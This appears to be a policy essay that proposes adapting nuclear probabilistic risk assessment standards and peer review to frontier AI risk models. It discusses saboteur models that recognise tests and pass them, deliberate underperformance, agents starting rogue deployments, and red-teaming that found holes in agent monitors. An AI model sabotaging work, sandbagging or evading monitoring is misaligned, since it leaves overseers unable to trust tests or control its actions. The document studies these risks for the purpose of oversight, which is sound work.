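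Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an AI model is a saboteur, meaning it would sabotage its work if it saw no sign of a test. The tests expose a saboteur with probability 0.9 if it mistakes them for real work, but if it recognizes them, it behaves well and passes. Any other model always passes. If a saboteur recognizes the tests with probability *r*, it passes with probability *q* = *r* + 0.1(1 − *r*). By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model which has passed is a saboteur is 0.1*q* / (0.1*q* + 0.9).

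| Chance of recognizing the tests | Chance of sabotage after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 percent |
| 0.5 | 5.8 percent |
| 0.95 | 9.6 percent |

In the last row, the reviewer learns almost nothing from the pass. More tests of the same kind would add little, because they would share the blind spot that could also undermine Anthropic's case against pervasive misalignment.

A model may recognize a test without changing its behavior, however. Researchers can compare a model's behavior when it mentions a possible test with its behavior when it doesn't, or make the same test more realistic and see whether the results get worse. If they find no difference, the test results become somewhat more credible. It is less reassuring if the model rarely says it suspects a test, particularly if the developer has trained it in a way that discourages such remarks, which peer reviewers could ask about.

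The opposite error is also possible. An AI model that mistakes real work for an exercise, as Claude may have done in the four break-ins, may do things it would otherwise refuse. In tests of ability, a model could do badly on purpose, so a low score shows only that it can do at least that much.

Records of real use avoid part of the problem, although they contain only the misbehavior that somebody noticed. Developers could also treat their own AI model as a specified adversary, much as the design basis threat includes an insider. Staff would tell the model to tamper with code or steal data inside a copy of the company's systems, then measure how often the monitoring caught it. Because the model is told to misbehave, the result does not depend on what it would choose to do when it thought nobody was watching. However, a model that did not try its hardest would make the monitoring look better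 than it is.

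## Writing a shared standard with capability categories

Two developers could treat dependence, switching attackers and test-aware AI models quite differently, and a reviewer would have no agreed basis for rejecting either treatment. Reviewers of nuclear risk models have one in the standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) publish jointly. AI developers could borrow its structure fairly directly, but someone would have to write most of the contents from scratch.

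### From technical elements to single requirements

The standard has a part for each group of hazards, such as fires, floods or earthquakes, and each part divides the analysis into technical elements. For accidents that begin with a failure or mistake inside the plant, the NRC lists seven elements up to core damage, including the search for initiating events, the analysis of human errors and the final calculation.

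Each element has high-level requirements, which state its aims in general terms. Each high-level requirement has supporting requirements, which set the minimum an analyst must do to achieve that aim. *A Review of ASME/ANS PRA Standard 2022* (Jung, Jin and Kang, 2024) gives the example of FSS-C4, the fourth supporting requirement under the third high-level requirement for fire scenarios. A reviewer can use these labels to tell an owner exactly where the risk model falls short.

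Guidelines from the power industry's research institute, EPRI (2013), describe one such case. The analysts had not adjusted their initiating event frequencies for the fraction of the year the plant was running, so reviewers graded the requirement "not met". Practitioners had objected to this requirement, but EPRI advised them to do the calculation anyway. Under the NRC's rule, an analyst still meets a requirement if most of the work follows it and the exceptions are isolated mistakes, but the owner must correct those mistakes or show that they don't matter for the decision.

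Jung and colleagues distinguish the standard, which covers what analysts have to do, from guidance on how to do it. This division would be useful for AI, where methods go out of date quickly. A requirement to measure hacking ability with a test that the AI model can still fail would have lasted, but one that named Cybench would have been useless within months, once AI models could solve all its tasks.

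However, general wording relies on reviewers' experience. The 2022 edition replaced nine requirements about electrical cables with one that calls for "a structured and systematic process". Nuclear reviewers can apply this phrase because they have seen many fire analyses and know roughly what a systematic one looks like. AI reviewers have seen very few risk models, so an AI standard should probably begin with more specific requirements.

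### What the capability categories grade

Many supporting requirements have different versions for different capability categories. According to the NRC, the versions differ in level of detail, realism, and how much they rely on data from the plant itself rather than the industry as a whole. Category I is the minimum, and Category II corresponds to current good practice. Reviewers grade each requirement separately, so a risk model can reach Category II for its failure data but only Category I for its treatment of human error.

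Requirement DA-B1, for example, covers how analysts group components when estimating failure rates. In EPRI's wording, they should group components "according to type and the detailed characteristics of their usage", as far as the data allow. Grouping by type alone suits Capability Category I. For Capability Category II, an analyst would also separate standby valves from those in constant use, and valves that carry clean water from those that carry untreated water.

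Suppose one type of valve has failed 4 times in 2,000 tests, or once in 500. If 3 of those failures came from the 500 tests on valves carrying untreated water, these valves fail about once in 167 tests, three times the pooled rate. A system that depends on them is much less reliable than one would estimate from the pooled rate.

The next requirement, DA-B2, keeps outliers, such as valves that nobody tests, out of the groups. An AI developer would break a similar rule if it measured how well its filters work on the public product and applied the result to contractors who worked with the filters off.

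Until 2022, the standard also had a Capability Category III for more refined work. According to ASME, the societies' joint committee removed it because Capability Category II already requires refined, realistic analysis of whatever matters most to the risk, and a standard of minimum requirements need not go further. The current edition, from 2024, keeps the other two categories. The ANS reports the same change in a companion standard, where the committee also clarified entries under Capability Category I that had read "No Requirement". Two categories seem enough for AI as well, since reviewers have so few examples to compare that they could hardly tell three apart.

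### Endorsement with exceptions

The societies write the standard, but the NRC decides how far to rely on it. In an appendix to Regulatory Guide 1.200, NRC staff respond to each requirement in the 2009 edition in one of three ways: no objection, no objection with a clarification, or no objection subject to a qualification. They add a clarification where the text is unclear and a qualification where they have a technical concern, supplying wording that would satisfy them in both cases.

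Some of the changes are small but important. The staff changed "should" to "shall" in the 2009 edition's provision on using outside experts in certain circumstances, because "should" does not set a minimum. They also specified that the search for initiating events should go down to individual subsystems. They take no position on the documents that the standard cites. A regulator could likewise endorse an AI standard's requirement for expert elicitation without approving every elicitation method that the standard mentions.

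Endorsements can lag behind revisions to a standard. The NRC's 2020 guide was still based on the 2009 edition, then 11 years old, although the societies had revised it in 2013. In 2024, Jung and colleagues still described the 2009 edition as the endorsed one and expected the NRC to endorse the 2022 edition soon. Such a delay is tolerable for reactors because they change slowly, but an AI standard that was 11 years old today would date from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT.

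### Reactors without an operating record

Reactor designs cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt have far less operating experience than ordinary plants, and some have none. The societies issued a separate standard for them in February 2021. The NRC endorsed it in March 2022 through a trial version of Regulatory Guide 1.247, according to NRC's *Endorsement of ASME/ANS RA-S-1.4 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Standard*.

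That trial ended in May 2024. In August 2026 the agency reissued the guide for trial use with minimal changes. NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026) explains that some technical issues remain, which the staff think they can best resolve by testing the guide on actual applications. Companies can use the guide in the meantime, but it doesn't contain final staff positions. The comment period closed on October 19, and a three-year trial follows. The staff will then write another draft and take more comments, so a final guide is unlikely before late 2029, more than eight years after the standard came out.

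The societies have also run trials. ASME/ANS's *Severe Accident Progression and Radiological Release (Level 2) PRA Standard* (2015) was issued for a 24-month trial, later extended to 36 months, with a list of questions for users. One question was whether a realistic technique for analyzing human error was available to satisfy a particular requirement at Capability Category II, because the committee had written the requirement without being sure that anyone could meet it. The writers of an AI standard could likewise ask users whether techniques are available to satisfy its requirements for test-aware AI models.

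These precedents support early use of a standard, but they don't show that the resulting estimates are right. A trial shows whether analysts and reviewers can work with the requirements. Risk is also easier to estimate for new reactors than for AI models, because new reactors contain many familiar pumps and valves, and their designers understand the physical processes that could damage the core.

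### A draft for AI risk models

An AI standard could have seven technical elements, each with a high-level requirement.

| Element | High-level requirement |
|---|---|
| Scope | Define the initiating events, end states and system boundary, and justify leaving out any scenario |
| Threat actors | Estimate who would attempt harm, how often, and how they would respond to safeguards |
| Uplift evidence | Support each estimate of uplift with evidence about the AI model in question |
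| Safeguards | Take credit for a safeguard only where and when it operates |
| Dependence | Identify causes that make steps succeed together or safeguards fail together |
| Uncertainty | Give a range for the result, and name the inputs that contribute most to it |
| Documentation | Record enough for an outsider to reproduce the result |

For misalignment, the AI model itself would be the threat actor, and the evidence would concern what it can do unobserved.

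The nuclear standard has a rule on scope worth copying. Under one of the screening criteria that Jung and colleagues reproduce, an analyst may drop an item that contributes less than 1 percent of its group's total, as long as all the dropped items together contribute no more than 5 percent. If the 560 cybercrime scenarios that Murray and colleagues listed all contributed equally, each would be far below 1 percent, but an analyst could drop only 28 of them. This rule would stop a developer from lowering its estimate by splitting one scenario into many small ones and dropping them, which the report card of Wisakanto and colleagues does not prevent. However, the developer would need at least a rough estimate for every scenario it dropped.

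Supporting requirements would be more specific. Here are three samples, each at two capability categories.

| Requirement | Capability Category I | Capability Category II |
|---|---|---|
| UP-1: uplift at each step | Estimate it from benchmarks or expert judgment, and give the reasons | For the steps that matter most, also test the AI model itself on realistic tasks that it can still fail |
| SG-1: effect of safeguards | List every route by which people can use the AI model, and assume a safeguard does nothing on any route where its effect is unknown | Estimate how often each safeguard fails on each route, including time switched off, and count only the harm prevented after attackers switch to other AI models |
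| DE-1: dependence between steps | Report the total with the steps independent and with the steps fully dependent | Model the main shared causes explicitly, and estimate each step separately for each case |

### Grading the ransomware example

In the running example, the estimated yearly loss from ransomware with AI is $123 million. This estimate meets none of the three requirements, but two of the failures are easy to fix.

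It fails UP-1 because the 0.45 chance of success at each step is an invented, unexplained number. SaferAI's real risk model for small firms would reach Capability Category I, because experts studied benchmark tasks and explained their estimates. It would not reach Capability Category II, because the experts judged a hypothetical AI model and nobody tested a real one on realistic tasks.

For SG-1, the example is pessimistic enough for Capability Category I because it takes no credit for safeguards. It lacks only the list of routes. Capability Category II would take much more work, including an estimate of the harm that remains when criminals switch to an open-weight model.

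The example fails DE-1 because it gives only one total, which assumes the steps are independent. Adding the total for fully dependent steps, $1.35 billion, would meet Capability Category I. For Capability Category II, the analyst could use the split between well and poorly defended firms, which puts the loss at about $615 million. Surveys of firms' defenses or insurers' records would have to support the split, or the extra detail would only make the estimate look more precise.

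### Which decisions need which capability category

The NRC expects Capability Category II to be enough for most uses, and accepts Capability Category I for some requirements in some applications. Occasionally an application requires more than good practice. For example, owners' risk models normally leave out pipe failures, but an owner that wants to change its pipe inspections has to add them.

Ranking AI safeguards should usually require less from a risk estimate than showing that harm stays below a limit. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the same measure as the most helpful. They think estimates known to be too low may be good enough for setting priorities, while enforcing a threshold may require cautious assumptions and upper bounds.

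But a ranking can also depend on a crude assumption. Suppose the developer can adopt only one of two safeguards. Closing criminals' accounts would bring the number of attackers back to 200, and better filters would remove AI's help with the four steps. If no one switched to other AI models, the savings in the running example would be as follows.

| Safeguard | Yearly saving if steps are independent | Yearly saving if steps are fully dependent |
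|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts | $41 million | $450 million |
| Better filters | $60 million | $210 million |

The safeguards' order reverses between the two columns, so a developer that met DE-1 only at Capability Category I would need Capability Category II for dependence before it could choose between them. It wouldn't need to improve every other part of the risk model. If the same safeguard had come first in both columns, the cruder treatment of dependence would have been enough.

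A developer has to meet stricter requirements when its estimate is close to the harm limit. With a limit of $200 million a year, the estimate in the example is below the limit if the steps are independent and above it if half the firms have poor defenses. The developer would need Capability Category II for every requirement that could move the total across the limit, plus an allowance for scenarios it left out. With a limit of $2 billion, the total would stay below the limit even if the steps were fully dependent, so Capability Category I would be enough for the requirement on dependence.

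### Grading the audit instead of the risk model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different set of grades, four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an independent audit of a developer can provide.

| Level | Length of audit | Access | Rough cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The AI system and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
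| AAL-2 | Months | Also staff, logs and safety documents | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Any AI model, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Deception that involves collusion or compromised monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

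Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

A high level of assurance does not imply a good risk model. An auditor with years of full access could be very confident that a developer's risk model was crude. A developer could also submit a detailed risk model to a three-week audit in which the auditor took most of the inputs on trust. A regulator would want to know both the risk model's capability category and the audit's assurance level, for instance that the risk model meets DE-1 at Capability Category II and that an AAL-1 audit confirmed it.

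The auditors would also judge a developer against relevant standards, but few exist. Brundage and colleagues describe one, AEF-1, as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. They cite its rules on the relationship between evaluator and developer, such as the rule that payment must not depend on the results. There is even less on methods of risk assessment, since the voluntary commitments from the Seoul AI summit leave these as open as the European and Californian laws do. Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues thought better standards for reporting test results would be a useful near-term step.

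### Is it too early for a standard?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) worries that all the talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Cotra works on METR's investigations of AI companies but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The argument is about the risk that humans lose control of AI.

No settled method exists for measuring whether an AI model would try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks. The risk is hard to limit with confidence even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly begin to improve itself much faster. Companies' safety claims are too general to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. If Cotra is right, a standard written now would contain detailed rules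 for grading claims that nobody knows how to test.

Cotra would first have companies and outside investigators produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. The investigators would form hypotheses about the risk and look for inventive ways to test them, instead of checking a company's safety case line by line. Publication would let companies learn each other's safety methods in enough detail to try them, which is legally and socially difficult to do in private. It would also bring outside scientists into the debate about standards, and they have less to gain from rapid AI progress than companies' employees do. Readers could also judge the evaluators, making it harder for companies to get away with hiring lenient ones. Cotra accepts that some material must stay private. METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out its prompts.

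Cotra still expects that the industry will probably need shared technical standards, enforced uniformly across companies and countries, so the disagreement is about what should come first.

The nuclear record partly supports this order. ASME issued its first PRA standard in 2002, 27 years after WASH-1400, and it covered only accidents that begin inside a plant running at power. The ANS added standards for external hazards in 2003 and for fires in 2007, and the two societies combined all three in 2008. A committee in 1976 would have had little to draw on besides WASH-1400, which was disputed, but by 2002 the owner of every American plant had carried out a risk assessment, so ASME's committee could write down what good analysts already did.

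The NRC approved cuts in testing without waiting for the standard, though, based partly on studies that followed no common rules. AI developers are likewise already releasing models based on their own risk reports, and they change those models far faster than anyone changes a reactor.

A standard could also help produce the evidence that Cotra wants. Documentation requirements would make developers record their reasons and data in a comparable form, which they could publish. Some technical requirements don't depend on new science either. A developer that already has estimates for each step only has to multiply them together twice to meet DE-1 at Capability Category I.

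The greater danger is that people will trust the grades too much. Readers might take "Capability Category II" to mean that an AI model is safe, and a developer with good grades might stop looking for flaws. Trial status would help a little, since readers would know that the requirements may change. Limiting the first version to what reviewers can judge would help more. For common cybercrime, where analysts know the main steps and have some loss records, a trial could cover all seven elements now. For loss of control, it could begin with scope, uncertainty and documentation, and leave uplift and safeguards ungraded until investigations like those Cotra describes have produced methods that reviewers can check.

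## Peer review by rival developers

Once a standard exists, someone has to grade each risk model against it. In the nuclear industry, analysts from other plant owners, reactor vendors and contractors do this. Rival companies' employees are obvious candidates to do it in AI, since few other people have built and tested frontier AI models, but they would be judging a competitor.

### A five-week review

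The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Performance of PRA Peer Reviews Using the ASME/ANS Advanced Non-LWR PRA Standard* (2020) sets out the peer review procedure for reactors that use coolants other than ordinary water. Its *Performance of PRA Peer Reviews Using the ASME/ANS PRA Standard* (2017) does the same for reactors cooled by ordinary water.

The owner starts by grading its own risk model against every requirement in the review and noting which documents support each grade. This lets the owner correct known problems early and shows the reviewers which documents to consult. The self-grading takes three or four of the 11 to 15 person-weeks that the owner spends on the whole review. An organizer, such as an association of owners, then arranges the review.

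A team usually has two to eight members. Each should have a technical degree or equivalent experience, at least five years in the nuclear industry, and at least three in PRA or the subject under review. Members should also have taken part in an earlier peer review, even if only as observers, though the owner can waive this requirement.

The independence rule automatically excludes only people who worked on the risk model itself. A reviewer may come from another of the owner's plants or be a contractor the owner is paying for other work. The institute allows this because complete independence can be hard to combine with enough expertise. The owner approves every reviewer, and the final report includes their résumés and statements of independence.

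Reviewers may spend up to four weeks reading documents off-site, followed by about a week at the plant. There they question the owner's analysts, inspect equipment and may ask for calculations with different assumptions. They check only a sample of the work. On the last day they present their preliminary results to management.

The team agrees on a grade for each requirement, either a capability category or "not met". A reviewer who disagrees can have a dissent recorded, though the institute calls this "highly undesirable" for the owner. Each problem gets a numbered record (SHA-A3-02 is the second under requirement A3 for seismic hazard analysis) that describes the defect, explains why it matters and proposes a solution. A record may be a finding, an optional suggestion, praise for a good practice, or a note that the team could not judge an unfamiliar method, which then goes to a separate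 group of experts. The owner cannot get a finding withdrawn by promising to fix the defect later.

An owner can close a finding through a new peer review, a review by the NRC or an independent assessment. In an independent assessment, two qualified reviewers, who may have served on the original team, normally examine each correction. They confirm that the owner has changed the risk model and its documents, and they sample other parts of the model for the same error. A "partially closed" finding still counts as open when the owner applies to the NRC.

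### Why plant owners help each other

In its model letter, the institute asks owners to name staff who can review other companies' risk models in return. Most owners have little to lose by agreeing, because they sell electricity in different regions and rarely compete for the same customers. But an accident at one plant can hurt them all. Camacho (2026) writes in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan halted what many had expected to be a nuclear revival in the United States.

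Utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island for the same reason. INPO continuously monitors data and periodically visits plants to examine how companies run them. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Membership is voluntary, but insurers refer to INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Members also save money by avoiding emergency shutdowns, since recovering from even a simple one costs about $10 million, according to an INPO executive.

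Newer companies have been less willing. In April 2026 Camacho reported that several reactor startups were reluctant to join INPO. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors, only Natura Resources was in INPO's program for suppliers. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small reactors. A third, Oklo, hoped to join as early as 2026, and INPO said it was in contact with most of the leading new companies. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, thinks newcomers are more likely to see INPO as red tape because they have not experienced its benefits. Nieh has justified plans for fewer NRC inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture, an argument that gets weaker if new companies stay out of INPO.

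AI developers resemble the startups more than the utilities. They have not been through a shared disaster like Three Mile Island, and they compete for the same customers worldwide.

### What changes when reviewers are competitors

Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), but only a few of them train the most capable AI models. If three companies review one another, each can draw reviewers from only two rivals and will soon be reviewing both of them. Hardly anyone at these companies would also have three years' experience with AI risk models.

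A reviewer who expects the other company to review its work in turn may be lenient. A reviewer might also exaggerate defects to delay a competitor's release, which a nuclear reviewer has little reason to do. To detect leniency, the organizer could plant mistakes, as Murray and colleagues did when they gave an expert falsified probabilities. Suppose a team finds seven of ten planted mistakes and 14 real defects. If the real defects are as easy to find as the planted ones, there are about 20, and the team has missed about six. A low detection rate could also mean that the reviewers lack skill, but a regulator should rely less on their review in either case. The organizer can control exaggeration more easily, by requiring reviewers to tie each finding to a specific requirement and estimate its effect on the result.

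Trade secrets are a harder problem. A plant's risk model mostly describes equipment and procedures, which would give another utility little commercial advantage. An AI developer's risk model may depend on how the company trained a model, what its monitoring misses and what its unreleased models can do. The Nuclear Energy Institute does not let plant owners withhold documents that reviewers need because they are secret, but owners can make them available only on dedicated computers during the visit. Such restrictions can prevent copying, but a reviewer could still remember a rival's training method.

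Competition law may also discourage cooperation, because rivals who meet to discuss safety could end up agreeing on prices or release dates. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had nevertheless proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) covers the effort to pass such an exemption as part of a larger law. Peer review is probably safer legally than most cooperation between rivals, as long as reviewers only grade a risk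 model and have no say in whether the AI model is released.

Even honest reviewers can miss problems with a method their own employers use. Six developers indicate in their safety frameworks that they consider how much risk their AI models add compared with competitors' models, according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. A reviewer from one of these companies is unlikely to object when another developer uses this comparison to call its own contribution negligible, and adding more reviewers from the six would not help much.

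### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's AI models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released AI models. Each company relaxed some of its models' safeguards so that the tests could run. The companies published the results in August.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one test, both kept a password secret from every user who tried to extract it, as did OpenAI's o3. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around an AI model's safety training, less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up. O3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest overall rates of scheming.

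Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for excessive flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight, among other things, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that none of the four seemed seriously misaligned. The o3 model was the most robust, while the other three were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

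The exercise also exposed weaknesses in the tests. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. In another test, OpenAI replayed prompts that people had devised against particular AI models, so it may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. Anthropic's researchers called the science of alignment evaluations "new and far from mature", according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*.

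Neither company reviewed the other's risk model. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to explore how the AI models tend to behave, rather than "estimating real-world likelihoods". Tests like these provide evidence for some of a risk model's inputs, such as how much an AI model helps with each step of a ransomware attack, but not for others, such as the number of attackers. A rival that uses only public AI models also could not discover that a developer had turned off its filters for contractors, or assess a model that the developer has not released.

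The contacts reported in 2026 were about standards and coordination. The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* that the three companies had been discussing such a body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordinated testing and auditing in September. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body could organize peer reviews, but the companies under review would control it.

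### A procedure developers could use

A team of six could have two members from rival developers and four, including the leader, with no ties to any developer. The rivals' employees would know how filters and monitoring fail in practice. The independent members should include a specialist in the harm in question, such as cybercrime, and someone who has built risk models in another industry. They would be more likely than the rivals' employees to question assumptions that all developers share.

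The organizer should choose the team. The developer under review could object to a proposed member, but only in writing and with reasons, whereas in nuclear reviews every member needs the plant owner's approval. The organizer should also avoid having two companies review each other. With five developers, this is possible even if each team has members from two rivals. With three, it is possible only if both rival members of each team come from the same company.

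The developer would provide a reading room with computers not connected to the internet, and reviewers would leave their notes there. Access would depend on who the reviewer works for.

| Material | Reviewers from rivals | Other reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios, estimates and the reasons for them | Yes | Yes |
| Test results and records of safeguard failures | In the reading room | In the reading room |
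| Training methods and details of unreleased AI models | No | In the reading room |
| Model weights, prices and release dates | No | No |

If the team cannot grade a requirement because the developer has withheld information, the grade should be "not met". Otherwise a developer could improve its grades by declaring the weakest parts of its risk model secret. Reviewers from rival developers would have to rely on the other reviewers for any grade that depends on training methods, and the review should list those grades.

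The nuclear timetable of about five weeks seems feasible, given that Anthropic's February and August risk reports were six months apart. Reviewing new methods would take longer, because the Nuclear Energy Institute wants reviewers to examine them in more detail than established ones. But the institute also allows experts to review a method separately from any plant's risk model. For example, a panel could review SaferAI's simulated experts once, and later teams would only have to check that a developer had used them properly.

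Reviewers would grade each requirement and record findings as nuclear reviewers do, but they should feel freer to dissent. With so little agreement on methods in this field, a team may be unanimous only because its members think alike.

Two reviewers, at least one with no ties to a developer, would check each correction before closing a finding. The developer would then publish a summary listing the team members and their employers, the grades, the findings, any dissents and the kinds of material withheld. The developer could remove secrets from the summary but not change a grade. Nuclear peer review reports generally stay private, but Anthropic has already released the pilot report by Bowman and colleagues, together with an internal review and an independent review by METR.

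### One finding, from discovery to closure

In the running example, a developer estimates that ransomware attacks on small firms cause $123 million of damage a year with AI. Suppose it wants to use the risk model to choose between better filters and closing criminals' accounts. A review team might record this finding:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | DE-1-01 |
| Requirement | DE-1, dependence between steps, reviewed against Capability Category II |
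| Grade | Not met |
| Observation | The risk model multiplies four average success rates of 0.45 as if the steps were independent. Firms with poor defenses are likely to fail at every step. |
| Why it matters | With fully dependent steps, the yearly loss is $1.35 billion, and closing accounts saves more than better filters instead of less. |
| Possible resolution | Divide firms by the quality of their defenses and estimate each step separately for each group. |

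The developer obtains insurers' records, which in this invented case show that three in ten small firms have poor defenses. With AI, attackers succeed at each of the four steps with probability 0.8 against these firms and 0.3 against the others. The average probability per step is still 0.45, but an attempt now succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.8⁴ + 0.7 × 0.3⁴, or about 0.129. With 6,000 attempts a year and a loss of $0.5 million per success, the expected annual loss is about $386 million.

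Two reviewers check the correction and look for the same error elsewhere. They find that the developer still treated the steps as independent when it estimated the harm without AI at $21 million. The developer's new figure for the harm added by AI, $365 million, therefore compares estimates made with two different methods. The reviewers leave the finding open.

The developer then applies the insurers' records to the case without AI. Attackers succeed at each step with probability 0.8 against poorly defended firms and 0.2 against the others, which preserves the old average of 0.38. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.124, and 2,000 attempts a year cause $124 million in losses. The estimate of the harm added by AI is therefore $262 million, which is higher than the original $102 million but lower than the developer's first corrected estimate.

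AI now makes little difference to the chance that an attempt succeeds, because most successful attacks are on firms that criminals could already break into easily. Better filters would save only about $14 million a year, while closing accounts would save about $129 million by bringing the number of attackers back from 300 to 200. Both figures assume that no one switches to another AI model. In the original risk model, better filters saved more.

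The reviewers confirm that the developer has changed both calculations and the documents that explain them. They then grade DE-1 at Capability Category II and close the finding. The public summary would give the old and new estimates and the reason for the change, but the insurers' records would stay in the reading room.

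## What outside reviewers have found in developers' risk reports

No outside team has yet graded a frontier AI developer's risk model requirement by requirement, because there is no standard to grade it against. The closest work is by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR has reviewed parts of several of Anthropic's risk reports and has done its own investigations of risks inside AI companies. It doesn't sell AI models, so it has no product to protect, but it needs the companies' permission to see their private information. The terms of that permission changed considerably during 2026.

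### A month inside four companies

Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal AI model, including its raw written reasoning, and shared private information about how staff used and monitored agents. METR tested the models and sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards).

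METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected the risk to get substantially worse within months. In PRA terms, the finding describes an initiating event and part of an accident sequence, but gives no frequency for either.

Some related tests of monitoring systems would be easier to use in a risk model. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's agent-monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported similar results after three weeks at OpenAI. Exercises like these directly test an assumption in Anthropic's case on misalignment, which is that monitoring would probably catch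 at least one of many harmful attempts.

The companies had no right to approve the public report on the four-company study, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact or anonymize private information about themselves, and METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. An AI company could drop out of METR's study without losing anything, whereas a plant owner that abandoned a peer review would have no review to show the NRC.

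METR acknowledged that, to keep good working relationships with the companies, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also acknowledged sometimes leaving out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question.

### Reviews of Anthropic's own arguments

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to peer review, because they start from the developer's own case. In March METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had given METR an unredacted copy dated February 11, and then a revised one on March 3. METR reviewed both versions, published both reviews and explained the differences in an appendix. It promised another review if changes in the public version materially affected its opinion.

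METR followed the same procedure in May 2026 for the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Even the updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The risk may still have been very low. Nuclear reviewers similarly grade a requirement "not met" without claiming that the core damage frequency is wrong.

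The review of the misalignment section of the August report was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Such reviewers can check whether two verdicts of "unlikely" and two of "somewhat unlikely" justify "very unlikely", but they must trust that the tests ran as described. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

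Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but changed none of their conclusions.

A developer can also find errors while preparing material for an outside review, before the reviewers have read anything. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found the ones containing Claude's fourth break-in.

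### Just under a factor of two

On November 5, METR published its review of the August report's section on automated research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress. This time METR had read a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data.

Anthropic was less confident in the private version of its risk report than in the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. In private, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested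 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

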